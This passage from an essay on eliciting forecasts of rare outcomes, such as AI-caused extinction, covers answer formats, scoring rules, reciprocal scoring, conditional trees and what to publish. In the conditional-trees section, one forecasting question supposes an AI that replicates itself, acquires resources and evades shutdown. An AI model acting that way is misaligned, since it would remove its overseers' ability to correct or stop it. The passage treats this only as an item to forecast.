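 a larger sample than most expert panels provide. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 points and each group has 50 people, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points. Splitting rapid progress may also remind people of real routes to it that they had overlooked, in which case part of the rise is an improvement. Publishing both averages is still worthwhile, because a reader who sees 18 and 28 percent side by side knows how much the list matters.

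### Asking for very small probabilities

The answer format can change an estimate of a small probability far more than the list does. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament surveyed 912 college graduates about the chance of human extinction by 2100. They first asked for percentages. Later they gave the same sample about ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Ezra Karger gives the medians in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

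| Extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", with examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With a world population of 8 billion, a 2 percent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 267. The examples contained no information about AI.

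The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. People who answer in percentages may stay between 1 and 99, and people who have just read a list of tiny chances may pick another tiny chance. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the least likely examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. A survey could separate the two effects by randomly assigning respondents to four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or "1 in X") and examples (common or rare events).

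Educated people with a professional interest in AI can also use percentages loosely. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15 percent. At the time of the interview, his team had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most experts had already thought about the topics and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the answer on AI risk by a factor of 600.

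Other surveys show the same instability. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes several that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 50 years ranged from 0.00001 to 1 percent. The means stayed between 11 and 18 percent, but much of each mean came from the 11 to 18 percent of respondents who gave a chance of 50 percent or more.

When people mark a probability on a line, they have little room to show small values. On a 10-centimetre line from 0 to 1, a chance of 1 percent is a millimetre from the end and 0.1 percent is a tenth of a millimetre. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that experts on cancer of the oesophagus disliked such a line because it gave them little guidance, and that they seemed to space their marks to look attractive. Picturing a hundred similar patients didn't help much either, because the disease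 is rare in the Netherlands. The researchers also tried lotteries, in which an expert compares a bet on the event with a bet at known odds. The experts often found the situations hard to imagine, and the method was far too slow for several thousand probabilities.

A logarithmic scale gives every tenfold change the same distance, so 0.1 and 1 percent are easy to tell apart. But its midpoint depends on the lowest value the organisers choose. The midpoint is 1 percent on a scale from 0.01 to 100 percent, and 0.1 percent on a scale from 0.0001 to 100 percent. The answer of someone who has no idea and marks the middle therefore depends on which scale the organisers used.

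Comparing an unlikely outcome with a known risk worked well in a demonstration during Karger's interview. Luisa Rodriguez first put the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she raised her estimate to one in 70,000, close to the actual figure of about one in 50,000. Karger points out that one success proves little. The sting question is also easier than questions about AI catastrophe, because people know how stings compare with lightning but have no similar sense of whether an AI catastrophe is more likely than a lightning strike.

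Known risks are more useful for testing formats, because researchers can compare the answers with the true frequencies. Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. After a few hundred participants, some formats seemed to produce more accurate small probabilities than others, but Karger warned that the result might not hold up. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists finding and validating such methods among the Forecasting Research Institute's aims for later tournaments.

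Any method that stops small weights from falling to zero may inflate them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) observe in *Improving judgments of existential risk* that people tend to ignore tiny probabilities until a question makes them salient, and then overweight them. The response scale can add to the inflation. If a survey accepts only whole percentages and lists five extreme scenarios, each with a true chance of 0.1 percent, a respondent who refuses to write zero has to give them at least 5 percent in total instead of 0.5, while one who writes zero for each gives them no weight at all. Allowing decimals fixes the rounding but not the overweighting caused by salience, so organisers who care about a very unlikely scenario should ask about it in at least two formats and publish both results.

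### Asking for a range of outcomes

Forecasters also need a range of outcomes within each scenario, and people who give a 90 percent range directly usually make it too narrow. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) made participants consider every outcome by dividing the full range of possible answers into intervals and asking for the chance that the truth lay in each one. If the question were about economic growth, a forecaster who thought growth above 10 percent was impossible would have to give that interval a zero percent chance.

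In three experiments, this method significantly reduced overprecision, the tendency to be too sure of one's accuracy. The improvement did not depend on the width of the range or the size of the intervals. Participants also considered a broader range of values when they later gave ordinary 90 percent ranges.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that part of the improvement was an artefact, because people may feel they ought to put some probability in every interval, even those they consider impossible. For example, a forecaster who is sure that growth will be between 1 and 4 percent might see two intervals below that range and three above it. If she puts a 2 percent probability in each, she has given 10 percent to outcomes she doesn't believe in, and the top of her 90 percent range is now above 4 percent although her beliefs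 have not changed.

To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one study, American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then gave probabilities for eight intervals, some gave a 90 percent range, and some did neither. All of them rated their confidence, estimated the chance that their prediction was within five points, and chose between a guaranteed 20 cents and a bet on their prediction that could pay 40 cents. Across ten studies, filling in the intervals usually made people more confident, contrary to the researchers' expectations, and sometimes had no effect. Hu and Simmons think allocating probabilities reinforces people's existing beliefs. They also failed to replicate the earlier finding that the method widens the ranges people give afterward.

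These results are a good reason not to use the method to reduce overconfidence. They are weaker evidence on whether it records unlikely outcomes accurately, because the studies measured confidence in a best guess. A forecaster could become more confident in 2.5 percent growth while still giving growth above 10 percent a sensible weight. A survey that needs the weight on extreme growth has to elicit it somehow, and using intervals is at least one way to do so.

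In the roulette method, also known as bins and chips, an expert distributes a fixed number of chips among intervals, and the piles form a histogram of her beliefs. With 20 chips, each is worth 5 percent, so she must give an outcome with a 2 percent chance either 0 or 5 percent. With 100 chips she can represent the 2 percent exactly, though placing them takes longer. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of work on clinical trials, reports that over half the publications used some version of the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a structured procedure for collecting expert judgements. Researchers evidently find the framework practical, but its wide use does not show that it is the most accurate. The review also notes that meetings with a facilitator take a lot of time, while surveys by post or email often get few responses.

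Organisers can avoid intervals by fixing the probabilities and letting forecasters choose the outcomes, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend for extreme events. A forecaster might give the level of growth that has a 10 percent chance of being exceeded, then the levels for 1 percent and 0.1 percent. She sees no list of intervals, so she can't drift towards giving each one an equal share, but she has to understand what a 0.1 percent chance means. Organisers can also ask for a realistic low, a realistic high and a best guess, and only then ask how confident she is that the range contains the truth. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which 80 percent ranges obtained this way contained the truth 68.1 percent of the time, which was better than in earlier studies but still overconfident.

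### Rewarding accuracy at small probabilities

A forecaster has more reason to think carefully about a small probability if she is penalised for getting it wrong. Organisers usually use a proper scoring rule, under which she gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock compare two such rules, the Brier and the logarithmic. If f is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, the Brier penalty is 2 × (1 − f)² and the logarithmic penalty is −ln(f), where ln is the natural logarithm.

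If the true chance of an event is 1 percent and she reports q, her expected logarithmic penalty is

−0.01 × ln(q) − 0.99 × ln(1 − q),

and the Brier penalty works the same way.

| Report when the true chance is 1% | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01980 | 0.0560 |
| 0.1% | 0.01996 | 0.0701 |
| 0 | 0.02000 | Infinite |
| 10% | 0.03600 | 0.1273 |

A forecaster who thinks an outcome has a 1 percent chance but reports 0.1 percent raises their expected penalty by less than 1 percent under the Brier rule and by 25 percent under the logarithmic rule. If the organisers deduct £25 under either rule for an answer of 50 percent and scale the other deductions to match, this understatement costs the forecaster, on average, less than a penny under the Brier rule and 51 pence under the logarithmic rule. Overstating the chance tenfold costs 100 times as much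 as understating it tenfold under the Brier rule, and about five times as much under the logarithmic rule.

The infinite penalty for a wrong zero matters because forecasters do give zeros. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds that between 3 and 6 percent of the tournament's forecasts on four extinction questions were exactly zero, and that at least two thirds of these came from superforecasters. Organisers can refuse zeros and set a minimum, such as 0.001 percent, but must then tell forecasters that the minimum is not a suggested answer. Neither rule removes the need for data, since someone who understates the probability of every rare event still scores better whenever none of them happens.

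Some people would penalise underestimates of catastrophic risk more than overestimates, since missing a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock oppose this because it would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. They would rather give policymakers an unbiased probability and let them consider the harm from each kind of mistake afterwards. This also makes the forecast useful to people who disagree about how serious those harms are.

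Forecasts about 2100 cannot be scored for accuracy soon enough to reward the people who make them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore propose supplementing accuracy scores with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' judgements. In one version, organisers divide experts into two teams that estimate how much a policy would reduce a risk, and score each team on how well it predicts the other's estimate. The hope is that careful teams will predict each other best by thinking hard about the truth. People who predict others' forecasts well also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this holds for distant ones.

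Reciprocal scoring can underweight unlikely outcomes because it doesn't reward a well-informed forecaster for dissenting. An engineer who knows of a flaw in a safety system might put the chance of an accident at 20 percent but expect the other team to say 1 percent. She would then expect to score best by answering close to 1 percent. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking for her own probability as well as her prediction of the other team's, and publishing both. They can also ask each team to predict how the other will answer when asked which dangers forecasters are most likely to overlook, an exercise that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call "Blindspot Spotting". This rewards people for naming outcomes missing from the list, but only if someone on the other team has thought of them too.

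### Breaking an unlikely outcome into steps

Few people can directly judge a chance of one in a thousand. They may do better by judging three steps, each with a 10 percent chance if the earlier ones happen, which multiply to the same figure. A conditional tree diagrams these steps so that other people can see which one a forecaster doubts. But errors multiply too, so if she puts every step at 20 percent instead of 10, her final estimate will be eight times too high. The estimate will be too low if she draws only one of several routes to the outcome.

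McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used the method to find which earlier events would change people's estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for events that would greatly shift their estimate, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would think extinction was if the event did or didn't happen.

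The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster's belief could change and how likely that change is. A simplified version of this measure is the average change in her probability. Suppose she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent. One warning sign has a 50 percent chance of appearing. She would move to 3 percent if it appeared and 1 percent if it didn't, so the average change is 1 point. Another sign has only a 1 percent chance of appearing. She would move to 22 percent if it appeared and 1.8 percent if it didn't, so the average change is 0.4 points. The second sign therefore ranks lower, even though she would change her forecast much more if it appeared.

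Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions compared were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The exact ratios are unreliable because they come from eight forecasters' quick judgements about distant and unlikely events. The study also measured how people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how they actually will.

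Conditional trees are better at finding questions than at preserving small weights. In the interviews, an event counted as plausible only if the person thought it at least 10 percent likely, though this could be conditional on an earlier event. Two 10 percent steps in a row can therefore reach an outcome with a 1 percent chance, but a single event with a 1 percent chance and no such earlier step doesn't qualify. A separate project that Karger describes in the interview includes an event this rule could miss. People sceptical of AI risk gave only about a 1 percent chance that independent evaluators would find AI able to replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown by 2030. If that happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. Organisers could keep such events by adding a second list, with no minimum probability, ranked by how much each event would raise the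 risk.

The interviews and question-writing also took a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that anyone repeating the process hold shorter interviews and draw one or two questions from each.

### Showing forecasters what their answers imply

Forecasters can answer carefully about each scenario and still give an overall forecast that doesn't reflect those answers. A survey can reveal this by calculating the forecast their answers imply and showing it beside the one they gave.

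For example, a forecaster might assign probabilities of 45, 40 and 15 percent to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. She gives a distribution of average economic growth in the 2030s for each scenario, and then an overall distribution. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Annual growth | If slow | If moderate | If rapid | Implied overall | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.75 | 3 |
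| 0 to 2 | 55 | 30 | 10 | 38.25 | 40 |
| 2 to 4 | 38 | 55 | 25 | 42.85 | 52 |
| 4 to 8 | 2 | 9 | 30 | 9.00 | 4.5 |
| Above 8 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 4.15 | 0.5 |

The last entry in the implied column is 0.45 × 0 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.15 × 25 = 4.15 percent. She said 0.5 percent, about an eighth of that. Both distributions have a median of about 2.3 percent growth, so a survey that collected only medians would not have revealed the discrepancy.

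The display doesn't show which answer is mistaken. She could raise her overall chance of very high growth, lower her weight on rapid progress, or expect less growth if progress is rapid. To keep the 0.5 percent by changing only the weight on rapid progress, she would have to cut that weight from 15 percent to less than 2. She still believes the 15 percent, but realises she forgot about electricity shortages when she imagined growth under rapid progress. She therefore lowers the chance of growth above 8 percent in that scenario from 25 to 15 percent and moves the difference to the row below. The implied overall chance of growth above 8 percent falls to 2.65 percent, and she accepts that figure, which is about five times her original answer.

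A program can check for simpler contradictions at the same time. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give the example of someone who thinks war is less likely in the next three years than in one of those years. Giving an AI catastrophe a lower chance by 2050 than by 2030 would be the same mistake.

The main drawback is the time required, since each question in the example needs 20 numbers in addition to the three scenario weights. Organisers would therefore have to save the method for the few forecasts that matter most. Displaying the implied figure could also lead people to accept it because a computer calculated it, even when their original overall forecast was better thought out.

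A randomized test, proposed here, could measure both effects. Every participant would give weights, conditional distributions and an overall forecast. One group would then see the forecast implied by their weights and distributions beside the one they stated, and could revise anything. A second group would get the same time and invitation to revise, but would not see the comparison. A third would work out the implied forecast by hand, because people in the drawing experiments did better after writing probabilities down but not after reading them.

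The main outcome would be the share of participants' weight on rapid progress that is reflected in their overall forecasts, measured only on questions where they expect large differences between scenarios. If the display raised the average share from 60 to 90 percent, and individual shares had a standard deviation of 60 percentage points, a study with about 65 people per group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Coherent forecasts can be inaccurate, so participants should also answer questions that resolve within a year. Detecting a difference in accuracy would take many more questions, especially for rare events.

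### What to publish

Readers can check whether unlikely outcomes have lost weight only if the organisers publish the numbers behind the headline forecast. The template below lists the minimum to publish, with the growth forecaster's entries in the last column.

| Item | What to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario set | The wording or thresholds that respondents saw, the date, any catch-all, known omissions, and any alternative lists | Slow, moderate and rapid progress; no catch-all |
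| Scenario weights | Each respondent's weights, the answer format, and the averages for each list | 45, 40 and 15 percent |
| Conditional distributions | Probabilities for fixed intervals, or at least the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, for every scenario | 15 percent chance of growth above 8 percent if progress is rapid |
| Implied distribution | Each respondent's implied forecast beside her stated one, before and after revision | Growth above 8 percent: implied 4.15 and stated 0.5 percent before; both 2.65 percent after |
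| Pooling rule | The formula, the treatment of zeros and extreme answers, and the result under at least one other rule | With a second respondent at 0.2 percent: mean 1.4 percent, geometric mean of odds 0.73 percent |
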